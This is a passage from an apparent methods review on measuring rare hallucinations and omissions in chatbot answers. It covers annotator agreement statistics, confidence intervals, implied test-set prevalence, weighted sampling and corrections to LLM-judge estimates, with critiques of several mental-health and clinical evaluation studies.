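*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a low kappa alongside high agreement "highly contradictory". It makes more sense when one looks at the positives alone:

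agreement on positives = 2 × both flag ÷ (2 × both flag + only the first flags + only the second flags)

This is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.50, when errors are rare and 0.98 when they are common. It equals one annotator's F1 when scored against the other, so it is easy to compare with a detector's F1 on the same answers. When positives are rare, kappa is close to this figure. The low kappa therefore correctly reflects that when one annotator flags an answer, the other is as likely to pass it as to flag it.

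The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, its estimate can never exceed 0.5. For yes or no labels it is

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of answers that the annotators flag. With rare errors this is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.039, and AC1 is 0.98. That looks reassuring, but AC1 stays high even if the annotators each flag 20 answers and have none in common:

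| Measure | Rare errors, 10 shared flags | Rare errors, no shared flags | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Anyone publishing a dataset with rare errors should report the four counts behind these figures, because readers can calculate any agreement measure from them. They should also report agreement on positives, and kappa with its confidence interval, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.7 in the first column. It is reasonable to add AC1, but not to use it in place of these measures.

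Verbal labels add to the confusion. A popular scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that the scale's inventors acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. The scale was made for kappa and does not suit AC1. Applying it to both would label the agreement in the first column "moderate" by one measure and "almost perfect" by the other.

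In the example above, kappa falls from 0.96 to 0.49 when only the balance changes, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare positives. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, nevertheless preferred it to F1 for comparing LLM judges with people because it handles imbalance "in a robust manner". Their two human raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on 448 yes or no judgements about answers to users with psychosis. That figure pools seven criteria, so it could hide poor agreement on the rarer faults.

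### A kappa that depends on three answers

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 22 vascular patient questions, such as whether to stop aspirin before surgery. Two vascular surgeons independently rated the 110 answers on separate scales for agreement with guidelines and risk to the patient.

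On both scales, the surgeons gave the same rating to 98.2% of the answers. The weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was only 0.491. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.019 (no agreement beyond chance) to 1.000 (perfect agreement).

These figures would result if both surgeons marked down the same answer, each marked down one answer that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 107. In that case, if one surgeon had changed one rating, kappa could have risen to 0.80 or fallen to −0.01. The surgeons agreed less often, on 89.1% of answers, when scoring how many details such as authorship and sources an answer displayed. But kappa for those scores was higher, at 0.898, partly because the scores varied much more.

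A senior surgeon settled the final ratings, in which three answers lost marks. If the pattern above is right, the adjudicator probably upheld both concerns that only one surgeon had raised. All three were faulted largely for what they left out. For example, the answer about blood thinners before surgery gave too little detail on kidney function and bleeding risk. Zhong and colleagues warn that the results cannot show that the answers were safe, because nearly all the ratings were at one end of the scale.

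### Disagreement as noise

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise, or random error that careful procedure should remove. Annotators get tired, skip a sentence or misread an instruction, and a second annotator catches many of these mistakes. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Many questions also have a definite answer. For example, "Anxiolyze-500" is not a real drug, regardless of an annotator's professional outlook.

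Clear instructions can also produce agreement on subjects where it might seem unlikely. Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested this on 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Six clinicians trained together on a shared rubric, and three of them independently rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and guided the user to human help.

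The three clinicians' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any number of annotators. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings (74.7%), two agreed on 113, and all three differed on one. The majority rating became the reference for testing LLM judges.

Evidence from HealthBench also suggests that doctors don't fall into strict and lenient camps. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

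Some of the disagreement also looked avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Builders could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to their questions, but this would make the questions less realistic because real users often leave such facts out. The gain would probably be small, since the difference between these kinds of cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

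Averaging scores also reduces noise, but it can remove the answer-level detail that a dataset of labelled answers needs. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts and four LLM judges rated answers in 1,000 mental health conversations. It averages each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before measuring how well the judges match the experts. Suppose an expert scores two of a chatbot's answers 5 and 1, and a judge scores them 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, even though the judge and the expert disagree about both answers. Averaging may be acceptable for ranking chatbots, but it reveals little about whether a judge can label a single answer correctly.

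### Disagreement as information

The opposing view is that some disagreement reflects an open question or a difference in what people want from an answer. Forcing a single label would then hide a choice that someone should make openly.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Their agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.147 overall.

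The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about answers on attention disorders, so their labels were least consistent on the topics where a mistake could do the most harm.

The experts disagreed most about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4. According to interviews, they disagreed because Expert C gave a high score only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

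The two psychiatrists had different ideas of what an answer must contain, and neither had misread the answers. The same problem makes omissions hard to label. An average of 3 would represent neither opinion, and an adjudicator would have to overrule one of them on a question of principle. As another of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues add that longer training might produce agreement only by teaching the experts to conform.

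The study has weaknesses as evidence about hallucinations and omissions. Its raters scored qualities such as empathy, which depend more on taste than a yes-or-no label for a false statement does. An intraclass correlation also falls when most answers deserve similar scores, much as kappa falls when positives are rare. With only three raters, one person with unusual standards can dominate the results.

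The paper is also unclear about its harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later presents Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 was the best score, C considered the answers safer than the other annotators did, which would undermine the paper's claim that C was consistently strict.

### What a rubric settles

Bentley's study settled the same question about AI reminders in advance, with a rubric that classed a chatbot's failure to remind users that it was an AI as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. With that rule, Expert A and Expert C could probably have given the same rating while still disagreeing about whether the rule was right. High agreement under a rubric is evidence that people can apply its rules, but the choice of rules must be justified separately. All six of Bentley's clinicians worked for Spring Health, as Bentley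 does, so agreement among clinicians elsewhere might be lower.

Builders can often split a disputed judgement into parts that are easier to agree on. In this case, one label could record whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and another whether it recommends professional help. Annotators should rarely disagree about either. The builders or later users of the dataset can then decide which of these an answer must include to avoid an omission label.

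Some evidence suggests that narrower labels improve agreement. When Reese and colleagues compared LLM judges with their human consensus, the best judge agreed perfectly on whether an answer had failed to suggest professional help. Agreement was much lower on whether an answer had embellished a user's delusion, where the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.34. Agreement between people also varies with the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers and reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user, but 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said.

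Annotators can disagree sharply even with a good rubric. The most common disagreement in Bentley's study was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, which accounted for 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians. An oversight could cause such a disagreement, as could a difference in outlook. The rubric gave the worst rating to a chatbot that never clarified whether a user at risk was having suicidal thoughts, so a clinician who missed one of the chatbot's questions in a long conversation could choose "high potential for harm" instead of "best practice".

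Giving annotators some of the same answers again a few weeks later is a direct way to separate slips from real differences of opinion. If they contradict their earlier labels, the disagreement is at least partly noise. If each repeats the original label and they still differ from one another, collecting more labels will not settle the disagreement, but a clearer rule might. Neither the HealthBench data nor the study of three psychiatrists includes such a test. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time, so individual experts' inconsistency could explain a good deal of the disagreement.

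### What happens when builders keep only unanimous cases

Some dataset builders discard every answer on which annotators disagree. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the test becomes easier, and when errors are rare, it also loses many of its positive examples.

In the example of 1,000 answers, the annotators disagreed on 20. Suppose an adjudicator would have found hallucinations in 10 of those. The full set then has 20 answers with hallucinations, and the unanimous set has 10. Discarding the disputed 2% of answers removes half of the answers with hallucinations and cuts their prevalence from 2% to about 1%.

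The discarded errors are also likely to be the subtle ones. Suppose a detector catches nine of the 10 hallucinations that both annotators flagged, but only four of the 10 that one annotator missed. Its recall is 90% on the unanimous set and 65% on the full set. Disputed answers that turn out to be sound are also the most likely to cause false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags five of the 10 disputed sound answers and 10 of the 970 undisputed ones, its F1 is 0.62 on the unanimous set and 0.54 on the full set.

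Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench are consistent with this. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of that pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure an answer's quality, but the pattern was still present, though weaker, when they left out the case in question. In the vascular study, keeping only unanimously labelled examples would probably have left one positive example instead of three.

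Builders do better to publish every annotator's label alongside the adjudicated one, as Zhong and colleagues did, because researchers can then score a detector separately on unanimous and disputed answers. Failure on the unanimous answers is a serious fault, but a low score on the disputed ones may mean only that the detector's labels match those of a reasonable minority. If adjudicators cannot settle a case on the evidence, they can label it "contested" and leave it out of the main score, as long as the builders report the number of contested cases.

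### A human baseline selected by score

Researchers also measure human performance by how well annotators agree with the final labels, and then compare detectors with that measure. Hussain and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.536 for people labelling their mental health dataset and describe their detector as comparable to an individual annotator. The average covers only 55 of the 233 participants, because the researchers dropped everyone with an F1 below 0.2.

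Dropping low scorers raises the average. The reported average is also the unweighted mean of five group averages, so four care partners count as much as 17 patients. Weighting the groups by size gives about 0.56. If the other 178 people all scored between 0 and 0.2, the average for all 233 was between 0.13 and 0.29.

That lower figure would be unfair to the participants. The paper does not give the number of pairs each person labelled, but if each had labelled a random batch of 50, about 37% would have seen no hallucinations and scored zero regardless of skill. Many others would have seen only one and scored zero if they missed it.

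Luck alone could therefore decide who stayed. If every participant had the same ability, catching half of all hallucinations and wrongly flagging 2% of sound answers, each would have an F1 of about 0.40 over a large sample. In random batches of 50, about 61% of them would catch no hallucination, score zero and be dropped. The rest would average about 0.68, although they were no better than those dropped.

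The ranking of the groups is weak evidence for the same reason. The general public averaged 0.667 and licensed mental health providers 0.426, but the groups that remained had between four and 17 members, apart from a single administrator whose score the paper does not report. Nobody outside the project knows how many people each group lost.

The losses could reverse the order of the two groups. Suppose 120 members of the public started and 15 remained, while 12 providers started and nine remained. If everyone who was dropped had scored zero, the public would have averaged 0.08 and the providers 0.32. These starting numbers are invented, but the published figures do not rule them out.

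The scores also depend on treating the final labels as correct, so a provider who rightly flagged a missing referral would lose points if the consensus had not flagged it.

A fairer baseline would give everyone the same answers to check, with enough positive examples that nobody's score depended on one or two of them. Researchers would use a separate set of practice questions to decide whom to exclude before seeing the main results, and would report how many people they excluded from each group. They would also show which answers each group flagged, because a group that consistently flagged the same kind of missing advice might have found a gap in the labels.

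## What a small number of positive examples can show

When a test contains few errors, a detector's score depends partly on luck. The mental health dataset of Hussain and colleagues has 87 hallucinations in 4,418 answers. That is enough for a fair estimate of how common hallucinations are in the set, but it gives a much rougher estimate of the share of them a detector would catch.

### Intervals for prevalence and recall

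A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, in repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The textbook interval for a share *p* of *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that this interval is too narrow for small samples. With 100 test questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a detector catches all five errors in a test, its measured recall is 100% and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty.

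For shares, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 87 hallucinations in 4,418 answers, it runs from 1.6% to 2.4%.

Recall is measured only on the answers with errors, so *n* is only 87. The best feature-based detector in the paper (a small classifier trained on scores that a language model gives each answer) had a recall of 0.673. The interval runs from 0.57 to 0.76, so the detector may miss anywhere from about a quarter to more than two fifths of all hallucinations.

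Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. To measure a recall of around 70% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 80 positive examples, and to within five points, about 320. At a prevalence of 2%, annotators would have to read roughly 4,000 answers to find 80 positive examples and 16,000 to find 320.

These calculations treat every answer as independent. If several errors come from the same question or conversation, a detector will tend to catch or miss them together, so the true uncertainty is larger. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

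### Five tests with 17 hallucinations each

Hussain and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, a common way to make the most of scarce data. They divided the answers into five parts, or folds, each with about the same share of positives. They trained the detector on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeated this until they had tested on every fold, and averaged the five scores.

With 87 hallucinations, each fold has 17 or 18, so catching or missing one changes a fold's recall by about six points. If the detector catches 12 of 17, the interval for that fold's recall runs from 47% to 87%.

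The average is steadier because it draws on all 87 positives, but recall should still vary widely between folds, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone. The paper's text cites a standard deviation below 0.02 for F1 as confirmation that the detectors did not overfit, or simply memorise their training data, but its tables give values of up to 0.226. For hallucinations in this dataset, only the detectors built on OpenAI's o3 model match the text, and their recall varies by about 0.02. Chance would normally produce far more variation with 17 positives, so the figure may measure something else, such as differences between repeated runs.

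### When a sample contains no errors

Sometimes annotators check a sample and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A sample of *n* answers without an error is therefore still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 answers.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this "rule of three" to real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study looked for serious omissions in which a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor a separate safety system provided crisis resources.

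Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 and found no such failure. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 0.5% of conversations, or 100 of the 20,000. In a separate search, clinicians reviewed conversations that an LLM judge had flagged but the safety system had not, and found three such failures.

The 0.5% is a share of all 600 conversations, most of which could not have failed in this way because only six mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbot provided crisis resources in all six, but six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 46% among the users who need those resources. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how far a person at risk can rely on the chatbot.

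The judge's recall in the random sample was 100%, with an interval from 54% to 100%, based on the same six conversations. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three known failures by the lower end of that interval and estimate that there were at most about 5.5 in total. This assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it catches, but both the chatbot and the judge could easily miss indirect mentions of self-harm. The researchers acknowledge that a sample of this size cannot detect rare kinds of failure.

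### Precision at the real prevalence

A detector's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the detector correctly flags a share π*r* of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)*f*. Precision is therefore

precision = π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

In the Ash study's random sample, the judge flagged all six conversations about suicide or self-harm and only five of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Because the prevalence was 1%, those five false alarms were enough to reduce even a good detector's precision to 6 out of 11, or 55%.

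Hussain and colleagues report a precision of 0.767, a recall of 0.673 and an accuracy of 0.751 for the detector in the mental health dataset. They say these results were achieved under "realistic imbalance", but the figures cannot come from a test set in which 1.97% of the answers are hallucinations. With so few positives, a detector with that precision and recall would raise few false alarms and classify about 99% of answers correctly.

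The prevalence that does fit the figures follows from counting the detector's mistakes. It misses a share π(1 − *r*) of all answers. For every *P* correct flags, where *P* is precision, there are 1 − *P* wrong ones, so false alarms make up π*r*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together these mistakes equal 1 − *A*, where *A* is accuracy. Solving for prevalence gives

π = (1 − *A*) ÷ (1 − 2*r* + *r*/*P*)

For this detector, that is 0.249 ÷ 0.531, or 47%. The test set must have been nearly balanced.

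The paper's description of its methods supports this. All experiments used cross-validation "with balanced sampling", and one set of experiments used 174 answers for hallucinations and 248 for omissions, exactly twice the 87 and 124 positives. Researchers commonly balance training data when positives are rare. The paper does not specify whether the test folds were also balanced, but its figures imply they were.

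In a balanced test, a precision of 0.767 and a recall of 0.673 correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 20%. At those rates, the detector would catch 59 of the 87 hallucinations in the full dataset and wrongly flag about 885 of the 4,331 sound answers. Its precision would be about 0.06 and its F1 about 0.11, compared with the published F1 of 0.717. If the test set is taken as 47% positive instead of 50%, precision would be about 0.07 and F1 about 0.13. For omissions, the same calculation reduces the best F1 from 0.637 to about 0.12.

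These figures are calculated from published results, not measured, and they assume the detector's original cut-off. A stricter cut-off would raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer hallucinations, and might give a better F1 at 1.97%. The calculations don't change the published recall, which is much higher than that of the LLM judges in the same paper. But anyone using the detector as published would have to discard about 15 sound answers for every hallucination found.

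### F1 scores from different test sets

The formula for implied prevalence also works on the other rows of the paper's results. The table below shows the implied prevalence for five detectors of hallucinations in the mental health dataset, along with each F1 recalculated for a balanced set and for the dataset's real prevalence. The calculations assume that the feature-based detector's test set is exactly balanced.

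| Detector | Implied prevalence | Published F1 | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1.97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based detector | 47% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RefChecker, which checks separate claims | 30% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3.7% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| o3 as judge | 3.7% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The published scores cannot be used for ranking, because the detectors were evidently tested on different proportions of faulty and sound answers. GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher published F1 than GPT-5, but GPT-5 would be clearly ahead on a balanced set. At the real prevalence, GPT-5 and the feature-based detector would have about the same F1. GPT-5 catches only 15% of hallucinations but wrongly flags only 3% of sound answers, while the feature-based detector catches 67% but wrongly flags 20%.

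GPT-4o-mini ranks first in the last column only because it raised no false alarms, which gave it a precision of 1.000. If its test set was balanced, it included only 87 sound answers. By the rule of three, the model's false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.4%. At that rate, its precision on the full dataset would be 0.05 and its F1 would be 0.07.

The second dataset in the paper, from Kaggle, has the same problem. The GPT-4o-mini judge's figures there imply a prevalence of 24.4%, exactly the share of hallucinations in that dataset, but the feature-based detector's figures imply 50%. The gap in recall between the two (1.6% against 82%) is informative, but the gap in F1 partly reflects the change of test set.

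### Balanced and natural test sets

A balanced test set is acceptable in itself, since detectors can be tested without a realistic error rate. In the four benchmarks with reference texts that Chen and colleagues compare, hallucinations make up 29% to 50% of the answers.

Balancing a dataset by discarding sound answers makes the false-alarm rate as uncertain as recall. If the feature-based detector wrongly flagged 18 of 87 sound answers, the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 14% to 30%. Precision at the real prevalence could then be anywhere from 4% to 9%, even if recall were known exactly. Annotators had already labelled 4,331 sound answers, and testing on all of them would have fixed the false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point with almost no extra work. A team with few positives can therefore balance the training folds and leave the test folds as they are.

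Small test sets also make it hard to choose between detectors. The Wilson formula does not apply to F1 because F1 is not a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes) and use the results to define a Dirichlet distribution. They draw thousands of plausible sets of underlying rates from it, calculate F1 for each set, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For a balanced test with 87 answers of each kind, an F1 of 0.72 has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.79. This includes 0.66, the F1 of a baseline that used only text statistics such as length and punctuation. Because both detectors classified the same answers, comparing them answer by answer could reveal a difference that the separate intervals don't show.

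Trying many detectors on the same few positives makes the best one look better than it is. Hussain and colleagues combined six language models with eight types of classifier and published the top three for each model. Suppose all 48 combinations had a true F1 of 0.65 and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest score would be about 0.74 if the scores were independent, but all the combinations share the same 87 hallucinations, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Testing the winning combination once on a separate set of answers would remove this inflation.

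### Finding more positives without distorting the result

Teams rarely have the money to label 16,000 answers, but they can use a rough detector to select the answers most likely to contain errors and have annotators label those. Like the prefilter in TRIVIA+, this selection inflates the error rate and leaves out errors the detector misses. Adding a random sample of the unflagged answers, with the right weights, corrects for both problems.

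Suppose a chatbot has produced 10,000 answers and a rough detector flags 500. Annotators label all 500 and find 100 hallucinations. They also label 500 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and find five. Each answer in that random sample stands for 9,500 ÷ 500 = 19 answers, so the five stand for an estimated 95 hallucinations that the detector missed:

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Hallucinations found | Weight | Estimated hallucinations |
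|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 500 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 105 | | 195 |

The estimated prevalence is 195 ÷ 10,000, or 1.95%, and the rough detector's estimated recall is 100 ÷ 195, or 51%. Without the weights, the prevalence would seem to be 10.5% and the recall 95%.

The recall estimate is still very uncertain because it depends on only five missed hallucinations in a sample of 500. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 0.43% to 2.32%, which implies between 41 and 220 missed hallucinations in total. The detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

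Labelling 1,000 answers at random would have found about 20 hallucinations instead of 105, but it would have measured prevalence almost as well, with an interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, compared with 1.4% to 3.2% here. The extra positives are useful for training and for studying the kinds of error that the rough detector can find. They help less in testing a new detector. Missing one of the 100 flagged hallucinations lowers the new detector's estimated recall by half a point, while missing one of the other five lowers it by almost ten points.

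The gain is larger when the rough detector misses few errors, or when the team divides the answers into several bands by score instead of two groups. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which concerns harmful comments online, recommends such bands for estimating recall and prevalence. Bands in which nearly all or nearly none of the comments break the rules need few labels, so annotators can spend their time on the mixed bands. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimates, because people still label a random sample from every band.

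*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit on notes of interviews with firms, where the topic of interest, wages, was rare. The researchers took 60 random paragraphs from each of ten score bands and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under simple random sampling. The spread of the precision estimates fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

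Some teams leave out the weights on purpose. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way of building image classifiers, samples across score bands without weights to get a fairly balanced test set with many hard cases. Such a set is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but precision measured on it does not apply to ordinary use. Publishing the weights with a dataset lets its users choose between weighted and unweighted results.

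Even a large random check finds few errors when they are rare. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled online conversations, and annotators rechecked 4,800 that it had called non-toxic. Four were toxic, a rate of 0.083%, with an interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. The upper bound is about nine times the lower. The paper calls this rate the model's false-negative rate, but it is the share of non-toxic labels that are wrong. Because toxic conversations are rare, the model could have missed a much larger share of them.

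### Correcting a judge's labels with a few human ones

Labelling every flagged answer still leaves most of the collection unread. An LLM judge can label all of it, but its mistakes bias the estimated error rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for machine-learning predictions in general, uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate that bias and subtract it. For an error rate, the formula is

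corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

The 95% interval is the corrected rate ± 1.96√(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*), where *n* is the number of human-labelled answers, *N* is the number of answers in the large set, *s*² is the variance of the difference between the judge's and human labels, and *t*² is the variance of the judge's labels. Since *N* is usually large, the width depends mostly on how often the judge and the human labellers disagree.

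Suppose people label 1,000 random answers and find hallucinations in 20 (2.0%). The judge flags 16 of those 20 and 44 of the 980 sound answers, or 6.0% of the 1,000. It also flags 5.7% of another 10,000 answers that have no human labels. The corrected hallucination rate is 5.7% − (6.0% − 2.0%), or 1.7%.

This correction removes the bias, but the corrected rate of 1.7% ± 1.4 points is less precise than the 2.0% ± 0.9 points from the human labels alone. The judge made 48 mistakes on a sample with 20 hallucinations, and the noise from those mistakes outweighs the benefit of the extra 10,000 answers. If the judge had missed two hallucinations and raised two false alarms, the interval would have been about ± 0.5 points. When chatbot errors are rare, the original method therefore helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are chatbot errors in the sample.

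A later version, *PPI++* (2023), largely removes this risk by weighting the judge's labels. It uses the data to set the weight between zero, which ignores the labels, and one, which gives the original method. With the first judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.24 and the interval shrinks to ± 0.8 points, slightly narrower than with human labels alone.

Whether a gain this small is worth the effort depends on how well the judge's labels correlate with human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the example has a squared correlation just under 0.2, even though it catches 80% of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

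Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, when they tested Alban, an assistant that helps an investment fund examine companies before buying them. Alban answered each of 121 questions 20 times from the company's documents. GPT-4o checked every sentence for hallucinations, and people checked a sample chosen to cover different topics and kinds of sentence. According to the human labels, 12% to 20% of sentences contained a hallucination, depending on the topic.

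The researchers combined the two sets of labels using PPI++, and the results were almost the same as those from the human labels alone. On some measures, the judge's labels matched the human labels little more often than chance, so the method rightly gave the judge's labels hardly any weight. As a result, the thousands of machine labels added little. Martinon and colleagues did not measure partial answers, their closest category to omissions, because judging them required very specialised expertise.

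The human-labelled sample must be random, or weighted to represent the large set, and must exclude any answers used to write the judge's prompt or choose its cut-off. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them. A judge tuned on the sample would seem more accurate there than on other answers, so the correction would be too small.

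### Correcting with recall and the false-alarm rate

A dataset enriched with positives breaks the first of those conditions, unless its weights are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction that can cope with it:

corrected rate = (judge's rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

The judge's recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* can be estimated on a dataset with any share of errors, as long as both rates are the same in the large set. They may differ if the dataset's errors are synthetic or unusually obvious.

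When errors are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *f*. In the example, the judge flags 5.7% of answers, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, which gives a corrected rate of 1.6%. If the true false-alarm rate were 4.0%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and if it were 5.0%, it would be 0.9%. A team measuring prevalence this way should therefore label mostly sound answers, to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to work out how best to divide the labelling between sound and faulty answers. A team that wants to measure recall needs as many faulty answers as it can find.

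### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. His software requires at least 15 human-labelled answers before it gives results, but that minimum is far too low for rare errors. If 2% of answers contain errors, a random sample of 15 answers has a 74% chance of containing no errors.

A paper on a dataset with few positives should give:

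- the number of faulty and sound answers in every test set, including each fold, and whether anyone balanced them
- each detector's four counts, added up over all the folds, from which readers can calculate every other score
- intervals for recall and the false-alarm rate, with a note of how many questions or conversations the positives come from
- the way each answer entered the dataset, with its weight if some answers were more likely to be chosen than others
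- precision at the prevalence expected in use, or at several if nobody knows it, labelled as a calculation if the test set had a different one
- the number of detectors and settings tried before choosing the best.

When a dataset has fewer than about 20 positives, a list showing which detectors caught each error is more useful than a percentage. Readers can then see whether two detectors with the same recall miss the same errors, and whether either misses the dangerous ones.

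## How well detectors work in sensitive domains

Many teams rely on a careful prompt alone when they use a strong language model as a judge to check a chatbot's answers for errors. Hussain and colleagues argue that in mental health the judge also needs structure designed with experts, in the form of narrow questions to answer and a separate step that turns the answers into a verdict. Fox and colleagues make a similar case for omissions in clinical notes. Structure helped most of the judges that the two teams tested. It is less clear how much structure a better judge would need, because some judges without it came close to the structured ones once the researchers changed the model, added examples or allowed more reasoning.

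### Fifteen scores and a small classifier

The detector built by Hussain and colleagues works in two steps. First, a language model reads the user's message and the chatbot's answer and gives 15 scores (13 by another count in the paper), in five groups:

| Group | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Lists the answer's factual statements and looks for contradictions between them |
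| Names and relationships | Lists the drugs, people and other things named, and rates how likely each is to be made up |
| Factual accuracy | Extracts checkable claims and compares them with established knowledge |
| Uncertainty | Rates hedging, certainty and vagueness |
| Professional quality | Rates relevance, emotional tone, style and suitability for a mental health setting |

The researchers add two scores from an ordinary LLM judge, one for hallucination and one for omission. They then train a small classifier, such as a set of decision trees, on labelled answers to combine the 17 numbers into a yes or no. For the answer about "Anxiolyze-500", the second group should give a high fabrication score, however professional the answer sounds.

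Hussain and colleagues reason that a judge looking for hallucinations has to rely on its own idea of what counts as one in a therapeutic conversation, whereas a model rating hedging only has to look for words such as "might" and "perhaps".

The table below gives their results for hallucinations in the mental health dataset. The published figures imply that all rows come from balanced test sets, so they are comparable. Precision would be far lower at the real prevalence of 2%. The false-alarm rates are derived from the published precision and recall.

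| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
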